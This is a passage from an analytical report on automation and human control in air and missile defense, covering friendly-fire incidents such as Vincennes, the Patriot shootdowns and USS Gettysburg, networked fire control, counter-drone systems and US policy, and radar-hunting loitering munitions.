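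The software's design may have contributed to the confusion. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number to match the one used by another ship, USS Sides. According to Bode and Watts, the old number then went to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have found an aircraft that really was descending, even though Aegis had the right data for the airliner.

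The Sides, which didn't have Aegis, received the same radar data as the Vincennes. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. The Sides was not part of the gunboat fight, which may explain the ships' different decisions better than their equipment does. The Pentagon's investigation named combat stress as a probable factor on the Vincennes. The Navy then spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays.

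An automatic system might not have fired on the airliner. The plane was flying at about 3,700 meters, far too high to match a rule for sea-skimming missiles, though it might have matched a rule for fighters.

The known friendly-fire cases in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran also seem to involve human decisions. On March 2, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested ground-launched missiles. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators had turned their attention to at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet.

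A single Kuwaiti pilot may have fired three missiles at the American jets while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to take credit (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

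On December 4, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. The finding was preliminary and was the military's first public explanation of the crash (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

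None of these accounts mentions an automatic mode. If pilots fired in both cases, the incidents reveal little about how well people supervise an automatic battery. But they suggest people choosing targets themselves also make mistakes when drones, missiles and friendly jets are in the air together. Poor preparation makes such mistakes more likely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation blamed rushed training and failed equipment after the Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024.

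### "Minimal but impossibly complex roles"

Bode and Watts see the Patriot and Vincennes cases as part of a wider problem. They used public information on 28 air defense systems, which at least 60 states have used, to study how upgrades had changed what software and crews do. They then examined accidents involving four of the systems. They conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may only have to decide whether to press a button, but has to do so within seconds.

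In their view, a supervisor needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening in the surrounding airspace, and be able to question the system's choice.

In January 2020, an Iranian crew used a Tor-M1 missile system to shoot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to decide. They tried to get permission but couldn't reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly too differently for the software to confuse them.

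The study is more convincing about the accidents than about the 28 systems. Its evidence on the systems comes from the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, which relies on manufacturers' marketing, government fact sheets, news reports and other open sources. Companies may exaggerate what a system can do, and governments rarely publish failed tests. Rules of engagement are also mostly secret, so open sources may not reveal that a system able to fire automatically seldom does so. Bode and Watts acknowledge these limits and describe their entries as indicative.

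Another weakness is that they use a system's response time, about six seconds for several close-in weapons, as a rough indicator of how little time people have to exercise control. Response time covers only the interval between the machine detecting a target and engaging it, so a crew with earlier warning has longer.

Studying accidents also can't reveal how often supervision works, because it leaves out the wrong engagements that operators stopped.

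### Control before the engagement

Supporters of automatic defense reply that people exercise control earlier, by writing the rules, marking out safe zones and deciding when to switch the system on. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted a version of this argument. In a 2020 document that Bode and Watts quote, it noted that Phalanx and Iron Dome operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a human override, and concluded that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control".

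Early decisions have a large advantage because people have time to think about them. Suppose a supervisor catches one wrong shot in five at the last minute, while safe corridors keep nine in ten friendly aircraft away from the batteries. Supervision alone would reduce wrong shots by 20%, corridors alone by about 90%, and the two together by 92%.

But in Iraq the military also made poor decisions in advance. Although it had more than a minute to decide, it used overly broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, relied on an IFF system that had failed in exercises and left batteries with weak links to headquarters. Setting limits in advance works only if the people who set them know what will be in the sky and how the software will react to it.

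Bode and Watts therefore want a treaty to require meaningful human control over specific targeting decisions, as well as limits on when and where a weapon operates. This is reasonable for Patriot or Aegis when the crew has time and an independent way to check the target. Applied strictly, the requirement would ban automatic tank protection systems, which leave no time for such a decision.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley considers this lucky, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, and Iraq happened to fire no more that Patriot needed to stop.

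## What happens when any sensor can direct any launcher?

A Phalanx gun fires only at what its own radar is tracking, so it endangers only what flies within a few kilometers of the ship. In a networked defense, a crew can fire at a target that only another unit's radar has detected. The US Navy first did this in 1994, and the US Army now has a similar system in production. Networking loosens several limits that make point defense easy to accept, because launchers reach farther and their crews may not see the target on their own sensors. It can also give crews better information and more time.

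### From separate radars to one track

The Navy's network is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, or CEC. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) conceived it in the early 1970s and explained its workings in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). The U.S. Navy's *CEC*, a fact sheet last updated in October 2021, lists 111 platforms that carry it. An engagement has four steps:

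1. Sharing: each unit sends the others its raw radar measurements of an object, along with any replies to IFF challenges. Ordinary military data links send finished tracks instead, which arrive later and with less detail.
2. Merging: a computer on each ship aligns all the measurements and combines them into one track, giving the more accurate ones more weight. Every ship runs the same calculation on the same data, so every crew gets the same picture.
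3. Choosing the shooter: each ship receives the status of every engagement on the network, and APL planned for the software to recommend which ship should fire.
4. Guiding: the firing ship steers its missile with another unit's radar data, even if its own radar never detects the target.

Merging can make a track much more accurate, because a radar usually measures distance better than direction. Suppose a radar is accurate to 10 m in range and 0.1 degrees in bearing. At 50 km, the bearing error could shift the target's measured position 87 m to one side. A second radar, viewing the target at a right angle to the first, measures that sideways position as a range, to within 10 m.

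The network also shares labels. An operator on one designated ship can enter rules for identifying tracks, and all the other ships apply them. The rules use an object's speed, its position relative to borders and air routes, and its IFF replies. In one 1994 test, the rules labeled most of the traffic "unknown assumed friendly", a guess that later evidence could overturn.

Whether an Aegis ship fires automatically still depends on the setting its captain has chosen. But CEC's designers wanted a ship to be able to use remote data as if its own radar had produced it. So a rule in Auto-Special, the fully automatic setting, could presumably match a track that the ship's own radar has never held.

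### Firing beyond the horizon

In a June 1994 test off Puerto Rico with the Aegis cruisers USS Anzio and USS Cape St. George, one ship fired at a drone using the other's radar data. This first attempt was easy, against a high-flying drone, and the testers stopped the firing ship from reporting its own radar data so that it had to rely on the network. Later shots were at drones skimming the sea behind heavy jamming. APL, which had led both the system's development and the tests, reports that the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases" but gives no count.

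To hit a target below its horizon with the Navy's SM-2 missile, a ship needs both a shared track and another radar that can see the target. The SM-2 homes on radar energy reflected from the target, so a radar has to point a beam at the target during the last part of the flight. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their own radar. Zinger and Krill's *Mountain Top* describes how the Navy tested a solution in Hawaii in January and February 1996. The equipment was too heavy to fly, so engineers put it on a mountain 3,800 feet above the sea to stand in for an aircraft. An Aegis ship then engaged low-flying drones beyond its horizon while the radars on the mountain tracked and illuminated them.

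By the horizon formula, a radar at that height could detect a missile 4 meters above the water from about 148 km away, compared with 25 km for a ship's radar. How much of this extra warning is left for a human decision depends on which ship fires the interceptor. Suppose again that an interceptor averages 900 meters per second and has to hit the attacker at least 5 km from the ship under attack. Suppose also that the high radar is directly above that ship, and that a second ship that could help is 40 km off to one side.

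| Ship that fires | Radar | Time to decide, 300 m/s missile | Time to decide, 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under attack | On the ship | 60 s | 16 s |
| Second ship | On the ship under attack | 21 s | None |
| Ship under attack | At 3,800 feet | Nearly 8 minutes | About 2.5 minutes |
| Second ship | At 3,800 feet | About 7 minutes | Just under 2 minutes |

Defending another ship leaves a crew less time to decide, because the interceptor has farther to fly. With only an ordinary ship's radar, the second crew has about a third as long to decide about the slower missile and would have to launch at the faster one before anyone could detect it. The high radar gives both crews minutes. But a navy doesn't have to use those minutes to deliberate, and Zinger and Krill present them as time for additional shots.

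### The Army's version

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System, or IBCS, applies the same idea on land. It merges data from every radar and aircraft on the network and sends each launcher tracks precise enough to fire on. Laird (2026) reports in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* that IBCS has reached full-rate production, at about two battalion sets a year. Poland has fielded it to control its Wisła air defenses, and the United States has chosen it for the defense of Guam.

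Laird argues that separate networks waste interceptors, because two batteries that can't see each other's engagements may both fire at the same missile. That seems right, but Laird is arguing for buying more of IBCS, and the article's evidence on performance is weak. Laird credits IBCS with an exceptional record over "roughly four decades of flight tests", which can't be correct for a program that began this century, and gives no number of shots or failures.

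The article's main example is also doubtful. Laird writes that Kuwaiti air defense operators mistook American F-15s for Iranian missiles during the 2026 war and engaged them without hitting any, and that IBCS would probably have prevented this. But three F-15s went down, and investigators came to suspect that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot them. If so, a better air picture on the ground would have helped only if it had reached the pilot.

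Laird also wants IBCS to serve Golden Dome, the planned missile defense of US territory, but doesn't discuss whether any Golden Dome launchers would fire without a person's approval. Golden Dome therefore adds little evidence about automatic fire so far. But defending a whole country would go far beyond the local defense that US policy exempts from senior review.

### How a network loosens the limits

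The area in which a mistake is possible grows much faster than the range. Against low-flying targets, a ship's own radar covers a circle about 25 km in radius, or roughly 2,000 square kilometers. If remote data lets the ship fire at such targets 100 km away, the circle grows to about 31,000 square kilometers. A captain can fairly easily keep friendly jets out of the last few kilometers around one ship, but not out of an area larger than Belgium that also contains airline routes. The network can stretch farther still. Johns Hopkins APL's *Demonstrations Show Satellites Extend Range of DoD Sensor Network Technology* describes three demonstrations of CEC working over satellites.

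The launcher may also be far from what it protects. The Pentagon's 2023 exemption for local defense already covers networked weapons located elsewhere. A supervisor on the launching ship then has to rely on the network to see the sky around the target and judge what lies behind it.

According to APL, firing on remote data is "essentially transparent to the combat system operators", which means it works much like an ordinary engagement. This reduces their workload but may also make it easy to forget that their own radar has never confirmed the target. If they have the time and a reason to look, they can call up a display showing which sensors are contributing to a track.

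A less obvious risk of sharing labels is that one error can mislead every ship at once. Suppose that three ships each have a 1% chance of mistaking a particular friendly jet for a missile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 3%, but the chance that all three do is one in a million. If they share one label with the same 1% error rate, the chance of any mistake falls to 1%, but a wrong label is then wrong on all three ships, and no crew has a different answer that might make the others hesitate. In 1988, by contrast, the captains of the USS Vincennes and the USS Sides reached different conclusions about the same Iranian airliner.

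Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that an AI system's misclassification could spread across a network before a human has time to stop it. APL's engineers had already seen a simpler version of this predicted problem in the 1990s. A rate of false tracks that was tolerable on one ship was often too high for a network, because each ship also received the other ships' false tracks. The engineers added software to filter them out.

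### Can more sensors prevent the mistake?

Supporters of networks reply that a crew with more data is less likely to misidentify a target. *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy briefing (Garcia 2018), lists more consistent identification and more decision time among the system's benefits. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant 2002) describes how radars that view an object from several angles can help to classify it. If one ship misses a jet's IFF reply, another ship that received it can pass it on.

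The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a strong argument for connecting sensors and launchers. A unit that had tracked the British Tornado on its way home could have told the isolated battery that the aircraft was friendly.

However, militaries may use better identification to take more risks. The surest way to protect friendly aircraft is to keep them away from the ships' missiles, but APL noted in 1995 that these keep-out zones limited how well fighters and ships could cover the sky. It expected CEC to let fighters and ships coordinate much more closely. If a navy relaxes its zones because the network can distinguish its jets from incoming missiles, its pilots are in more danger when the network fails.

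### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew, who were in charge of air defense for the carrier group, had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

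The firing was not automatic. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla's analysis of the Navy's redacted investigation, identifies the ship's air defense officer, tactical action officer and captain as involved in the engagement. The crew announced by radio that the ship was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles, and went through a similar sequence for the second jet about 40 seconds later. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Published accounts of the investigation also don't describe the ship as firing on another unit's radar data.

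Networking contributed to the shootdown mainly through its failures. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had broken down an average of 11 times a day in the previous week, and five times in the last five hours. The ship didn't report this to the strike group (Shukla). Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had been out for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar (TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

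The sailors on watch thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". They didn't know that IFF wasn't working, so the lack of a friendly reply seemed to be evidence of an attack. If they had known, they would have had reason to doubt that an unidentified object was hostile.

CEC's role is less certain. Before the Navy released its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that CEC was down that night and would otherwise have identified the jet. Accounts of the investigation mention faults in CEC, including a failure to match IFF replies to its tracks, but not a complete outage.

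Other evidence could have made the captain hesitate. By Shukla's account, the first jet was flying at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier to land. That is about 154 meters per second, roughly half the likely speed of the Houthi missile that the USS Gravely had shot down 11 months earlier. A spoken report from the crew might have prevented the shot. Eyer writes that one of the cruiser's operators recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's software.

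People elsewhere in the strike group could also have intervened. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The group ran on "command by negation", under which a ship's captain may act unless a superior objects. People supervise a gun in automatic mode in a similar way, with software in place of the captain, and the strike group's supervision failed much as supervision of a gun can. At 11:25 p.m., according to the report, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the Gettysburg had called a missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, long after the second missile had been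 fired. The investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped that second shot.

The Navy mostly blamed the captain, who made the final decision and could have learned that his equipment was unreliable. But the equipment would still have been unreliable under a more careful captain. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis (TWZ).

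A fault shared by the whole fleet also weakens the argument that more sensors make identification safer. If three ships each have a 10% chance of missing a jet's IFF reply, and the failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. If the same software error causes all the failures, all three could miss it one time in ten, and adding more ships wouldn't help.

Shukla concludes that command by negation suits a force whose links and identification systems all work, and that the strike group needed tighter control once it knew that some of its own had faults. For example, it could have required the Gettysburg to get the carrier's agreement before firing at an unknown track. If getting agreement took 20 seconds, a crew would have time for it against the slower sea-skimming missile, which allows 60 seconds, but not against the faster one, which allows 16.

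## Do drone attacks widen what automatic defense may do?

Cheap attack drones are slow enough that a crew usually has minutes to judge one. The best-known type, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, flies its explosive warhead into the target at roughly 50 meters per second, a little slower than a small propeller plane cruises. But a raid can bring more drones than the crew can handle, so the case for firing at them automatically rests almost entirely on their numbers rather than their speed.

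Drones fit the other two conditions for automatic fire less well than missiles do. A gun that identifies threats by their motion works less well once its crew lowers the minimum speed to include drones. Defenders also prefer to stop drones several kilometers out, where it may be unclear what a drone will hit or whether it is attacking. In peacetime, many drones are not attacking. FPRI's *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025) reports that the United States has more than a million lawfully registered small drones, and that intruders near restricted sites are often hobbyists who flew too close.

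### What runs short in a raid

Ukraine uses interceptor drones, small aircraft that fly into an attacking drone or explode beside it. Most still need a pilot at the controls, according to Brett Velicovich, president of the American manufacturer Powerus, quoted in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026). He said that the US government sent Ukrainian interceptors to the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, but that other countries lack Ukraine's brigades of experienced drone pilots. Velicovich was promoting a model that flies itself, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of pilots, but the arithmetic supports him.

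In the earlier example, a base detects 40 drones 193 seconds before they arrive. A pilot whose interceptor flies at 80 meters per second meets the first drone after about 74 seconds, some 6 km from the base. Launching each new interceptor takes 15 seconds, so the same pilot can meet a second drone about 3 km out and a third at 1.5 km. To stop every drone at least 2 km away, the base needs 20 pilots, because each can handle only two. Five people who spend 15 seconds on each drone can approve all 40 targets in time to meet the same 2 km limit.

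Software that only flies the interceptors would therefore replace 20 skilled pilots. Letting it also choose the targets would replace five more people, whose job requires much less flight training. The shortage of pilots is a good reason to automate the flying, but a much weaker reason to let software choose the targets.

Defenders can also run out of ammunition. Terrill cites a Congressional Budget Office analysis that the United States had used roughly two-thirds of its stock of certain missile-defense interceptors by August 1, 2026. Faster approval doesn't relieve this shortage, and an automatic system that fired at decoys or stray hobby drones would worsen it.

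### Gun turrets and interceptor drones

The land version of Phalanx is a working automatic gun turret, but its crew still decides when to switch on the automatic mode and judges whether aircraft are in the line of fire. Newer systems are harder to judge because much of the public information about them comes from their makers. *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech* (Albon, 2024) reports that the contractor Leidos displayed AirShield, which can detect and track drones autonomously from a vehicle, at a trade show in 2024. Autonomous tracking doesn't show that AirShield would attack a drone without approval, since most air defenses track objects automatically.

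Powerus has automated its interceptors in stages. Pilots fly the Guardian 1 by hand, as they do the Ukrainian drones it copies. The Guardian 2 launches toward a drone that a radar has found, but a person has to steer the final approach. With the Guardian 3, which the company unveiled in October 2026, the radar's cue triggers the launch, and the interceptor finds and strikes the drone by itself. This account of the Guardian 3 is Velicovich's description of a new product, not a record of combat use. A military that bought it could still require an operator to approve each launch.

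Terminal guidance automates the end of the flight, unlike the Guardian 2, which automates the start. A pilot flies the interceptor close to the target and marks the target on a camera image, then software steers the rest of the way. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link or when the pilot isn't skilled enough to hit a small moving object. In US terms, such an interceptor is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. Velicovich's remark suggests that most Ukrainian interceptors still need a pilot all the way to the target, but one manufacturer's comment is weak evidence about Ukraine's defenses as a whole.

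### Replicator 2

The Pentagon's main program for defending its bases against small drones began in September 2024 as Replicator 2. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told reporters that the Army was especially interested in AI to help decide how to engage a drone. He described the problem as detecting the drone, working out what to do, and having a weapon that can act "if you're allowed" (Albon). Software that recommends a response would fit this description just as well as software that carries one out.

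The program has bought little so far. The Pentagon chose finalists for a live demonstration in July 2025 (Albon, *Pentagon picks finalists for Replicator 2 counter-drone demo*, 2025). It then handed the program to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which now calls it Domestic Shield (Joint Interagency Task Force 401, *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*, 2026). The first purchase, in January 2026, was two DroneHunter F700 interceptors. They cost $3.5 million and were due at two undisclosed bases in April for testing and use (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *DOD Task Force Moves Closer to Launching a Counter-Drone Shopping Site*).

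The DroneHunter uses radar and AI to find and follow a small drone, catches it in a tethered net and tows it away. *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase* (Scher, 2026) doesn't specify whether an operator has to approve the capture. A mistaken capture would do much less harm than a mistaken missile launch, because the net avoids an explosion and falling wreckage. But a photographer could still lose a drone, or the interceptor could endanger a helicopter by flying into its path.

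### Automatic gun runs by fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots now shoot down many drones with laser-guided rockets, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Air-to-air missiles cost about half a million dollars or more. A burst from the aircraft's gun costs hundreds or thousands, so stopping 100 drones might cost less than $1 million with guns and at least $50 million with missiles. But pilots treat the gun as a last resort because they have to fly close to a small, slow target, sometimes at night or near the ground, and can collide with it or be caught in its warhead's explosion.

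Rogoway (2026), in *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones*, proposes that software fly a fighter's gun attacks on drones. The pilot would lock the sensors onto a drone and choose one of several preset attacks, depending on the weather, the urgency and what is on the ground. The computer would then steer the plane, aim and fire from as far away as the gun allows, while the pilot watched and could abort. This is a journalist's suggestion, not a military program, although engineers have worked on automatic aerial gunnery since the Second World War.

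Rogoway describes the pilot as "on the loop", but under the Pentagon's definitions the system would be semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks each target. The system would automate flying and shooting, which a computer might do more safely than a tired pilot.

Identification would remain difficult. The pilot can check the target through a camera pod in clear weather, but in cloud might approve a radar-guided shot at something nobody had seen. Rounds that miss can travel for miles and explode where they land. Software could hold fire when there is a town behind the drone, but only if its maps and predictions were accurate. A ship's captain can study the surroundings of one gun before switching it on, while a fighter may cross several towns in a single sortie.

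The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 report asks the Air Force to present, by March 31, 2027, a plan for autonomous or semi-autonomous air-to-air systems, according to *USAF*, an article in Greek (Karaiosifidis, 2026). The committee cited Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, which involved about 300 drones and missiles, and the cost and limited stocks of interceptors. The request does not specify whether a pilot would select each target.

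### Bases and cities at home

An American base may be next to an airport and have families living on it, so its commander can't clear the surrounding area as easily as a captain can at sea. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs Joint Interagency Task Force-401, told reporters that a defense for critical infrastructure in the United States would probably not use an explosive warhead (U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025)).

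Jamming avoids explosions but can disrupt the radar, radio and GPS of passing airliners. It also does not require senior review, one of the main checks on automatic weapons, because the Pentagon's directive separately exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A jammer could therefore select drones automatically without meeting the conditions that apply to a gun, even if its signal reached well beyond the base.

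Within the United States, the law is stricter than the directive. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code protects military personnel who act against drones over certain domestic sites. A site qualifies only if it directly serves one of nine missions and the defense secretary, in consultation with the transportation secretary, identifies it through a risk assessment. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in January that the Pentagon had no clear policy for deciding which sites qualified. The task force says it has since clarified the guidance, and the inspector general closed one of its recommendations in February.

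A policy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in December 2025 gives commanders more freedom to respond to drones. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon), they may act beyond the fence line and treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat. The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and expects commanders to consider the "totality of circumstances".

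This widens what commanders may defend against, but it is poorly suited to automatic fire because a machine needs exact criteria and the department chose not to write any. Treating surveillance as a threat also extends defense beyond attacks, since a drone taking photographs isn't attacking anything. The directive exempts automatic fire from senior review only when it is used to intercept attacks, so a gun that automatically shot down camera drones would need that review.

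Ross also told reporters that operators need the authority to decide on the spot, because a small drone can become a threat before they can ask a superior. He was arguing for moving the decision from senior officers to trained operators, so a person would still make it. That person must judge whether a drone is hostile. If 99 of every 100 intruders are hobbyists, a system that recognizes drones perfectly but attacks all of them will attack the wrong target 99% of the time.

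Some counter-drone weapons are far from automatic. With the SMASH 2000L, a rifle sight, a person picks the drone and pulls the trigger, and the sight times the shot. Airmen in Wyoming trained with it in May 2026, according to a photo caption in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026).

The government has also tried to make the airspace easier to control. In October, three departments barred unauthorized drones at the southern border, and Hegseth vowed to shoot down those flown by drug cartels (Nagle 2026, *Departments of Defense, Transportation, and Homeland Security Announce Southern Border Drone Ban*). The ban removes some innocent traffic, but some of the remaining drones will belong to people who never heard about it.

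In November, five departments signed an agreement under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will quickly assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it judges the risk too high. Hegseth said the military had shown at the border that it could use lasers safely alongside civilian aviation. The departments didn't publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what error rate the FAA would accept or whether it would treat an automatic mode differently.

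### What the "risk of inaction" memo changes

Hegseth issued a memo on counter-drone approvals on September 28, 2026, and a corrected copy on November 5. According to Vincent, the corrected copy instructs senior Pentagon and military officials to record any delay or denial of their counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. These requests are for permission to use counter-drone systems, not for permission to fire at a particular drone.

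*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces the department's summary of the first version, lists the main changes:

- An official who denies a request has to give written reasons. If nobody acts on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office.
- Officials should grant interim or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
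- Lawyers should generally finish their review of a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share the result.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The memo also orders a single approval process for counter-drone software, to cut waits from months to days or weeks (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The November correction mainly changes how completed legal reviews reach the General Counsel. They now go through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy.

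None of this permits automatic fire. According to the department's summary, the memo doesn't change existing policies on how the military uses counter-drone systems, including under section 130i, and doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. An automatic gun outside the exemption would still need senior review.

The memo could still make automatic weapons easier to field, because it makes refusal harder for the official responsible. Someone who turns down a system because nobody has measured how often it picks the wrong target must explain that decision in writing. The published accounts mention no matching record of a "risk of action" for someone who approves it. Ten days may be enough to review a net, but it is much less likely to be enough for a learned classifier that will operate near an airport, unless the developers have already tested it. A system that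 is safe in an empty desert could also endanger people at a base in a city, and reviewers would miss this if they treated both as the same use.

### Which condition fails first

A single slow drone does not meet the time condition, whatever the weapon, because a person has time to judge it before it arrives. US policy has already dropped that condition for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles but keeps it for crewed bases and ships. A large raid can meet the time condition, and the condition most likely to fail then depends on the weapon and the place.

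| Case | Status | What a person still approves | Condition that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based Phalanx used against drones | Gun in service | Switching on automatic mode with the line of fire clear | Time-critical, unless many drones arrive together |
| Hand-flown interceptor | In use in Ukraine | The target and the whole attack | None, because it isn't automatic |
| Guardian 3 | Manufacturer's announcement | Apparently only switching the system on | Bounded |
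| DroneHunter at a US base | Two bought in 2026 | Not public | Defensive, if the drone is only watching |
| Automatic fighter gun run | Journalist's proposal | The target and type of attack | Bounded |

An automatic interceptor is harder to confine to a small area than a gun because it flies farther. If it can meet drones 6 km from a base in any direction, it can strike anywhere in an area of about 113 square kilometers, 16 times the area a Phalanx covers at its effective range. In wartime, a military can close that airspace, and people on the ground may prefer falling wreckage to a drone hitting an apartment block. A commander in peacetime has a much weaker case for accepting the same risk to stop a drone that may only be carrying a camera.

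## Do radar-hunting munitions show that automatic attack is already accepted outside defense?

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, finds and attacks enemy radars without anyone approving the target. Israel has had it since at least 1994 and has sold it to several other countries. Harpy is an offensive weapon that searches a wide area, and its crew doesn't have to fire within seconds to survive, so it doesn't meet the usual conditions for automatic fire at missiles. Its history suggests that governments care more about what a weapon attacks than about whether it is used for defense. But researchers have counted only about six owners, which is weak evidence that governments in general accept it.

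### How Harpy finds a radar

Harpy weighs 114 kg and has a wingspan of 2.4 meters, according to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. Crews launch it from a canister on a truck or ship, and its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that they don't need to know where the target is. An attack has four steps:

1. Before launch, the crew enters a search area and the radio frequencies of the radars that Harpy may attack.
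2. Harpy flies to the area and circles while its receiver searches for those frequencies.
3. If a signal matches, Harpy steers toward the source and dives into it.
4. If the radar goes off the air first, Harpy breaks off and resumes circling.

Steering by the enemy's transmissions is called anti-radiation homing. It works at long range because a radar's signal only has to travel one way to reach Harpy, but has to bounce back before the radar can detect Harpy. Doubling the distance cuts the one-way signal to a quarter of its strength and the returning echo to a sixteenth, so Harpy can often detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect Harpy.

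Published figures for Harpy's endurance vary. Boulanin and Verbruggen give 2 hours for the original and 9 hours for the Harpy NG, a 2016 version that covers more frequencies. Watts and Bode give 9 hours for Harpy, probably because IAI now sells an improved model under the old name. IAI claims over 40 years of field experience in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), which would put the weapon's first use before 1985. That seems too early, since Israel developed it during the 1980s and early 1990s.

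### Ordinary missiles, Harop and Tacit Rainbow

Air forces have long used anti-radiation missiles such as the American HARM, but a pilot fires a HARM at a particular radar. Scharre and Horowitz explain the difference between HARM and Harpy by flight time. A HARM with a range of 90 km and a speed of 1,200 km per hour flies for about four and a half minutes, so it would be wasted if no radar was already there. Harpy, with a range of 500 km at 185 km per hour, can stay up for 2.7 hours and wait for one.

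The longer flight also means the crew's information is older when Harpy strikes. A truck driving at 50 km per hour covers less than 4 km during a HARM's flight but 135 km during Harpy's. An officer who fires a HARM has a fairly good idea of what is near the target, while one who launches Harpy may not even know which town it will end up near.

IAI's later Harop carries a camera, and an operator normally watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen also list a fully autonomous mode, which they think militaries reserve for attacks on air defenses.

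Before Harpy, the United States tried to build a similar weapon. Northrop's Tacit Rainbow, which first flew in 1984, was a jet-powered missile that bombers or fighters would launch in swarms ahead of a raid. North Vietnamese crews had defeated earlier radar-seeking missiles by switching their radars off and on, but Tacit Rainbow could circle until a radar came back on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. It could succeed without hitting anything, because a radar that stays off to avoid attack can't guide missiles at the bombers.

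Problems with the software that recognized radars pushed the program far over budget, according to *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*. The Air Force canceled it in 1991, a year before production was due to start. Both accounts give the budget as the reason, and neither mentions any objection to a missile that chose its own target.

### The dispute over China's Harpys

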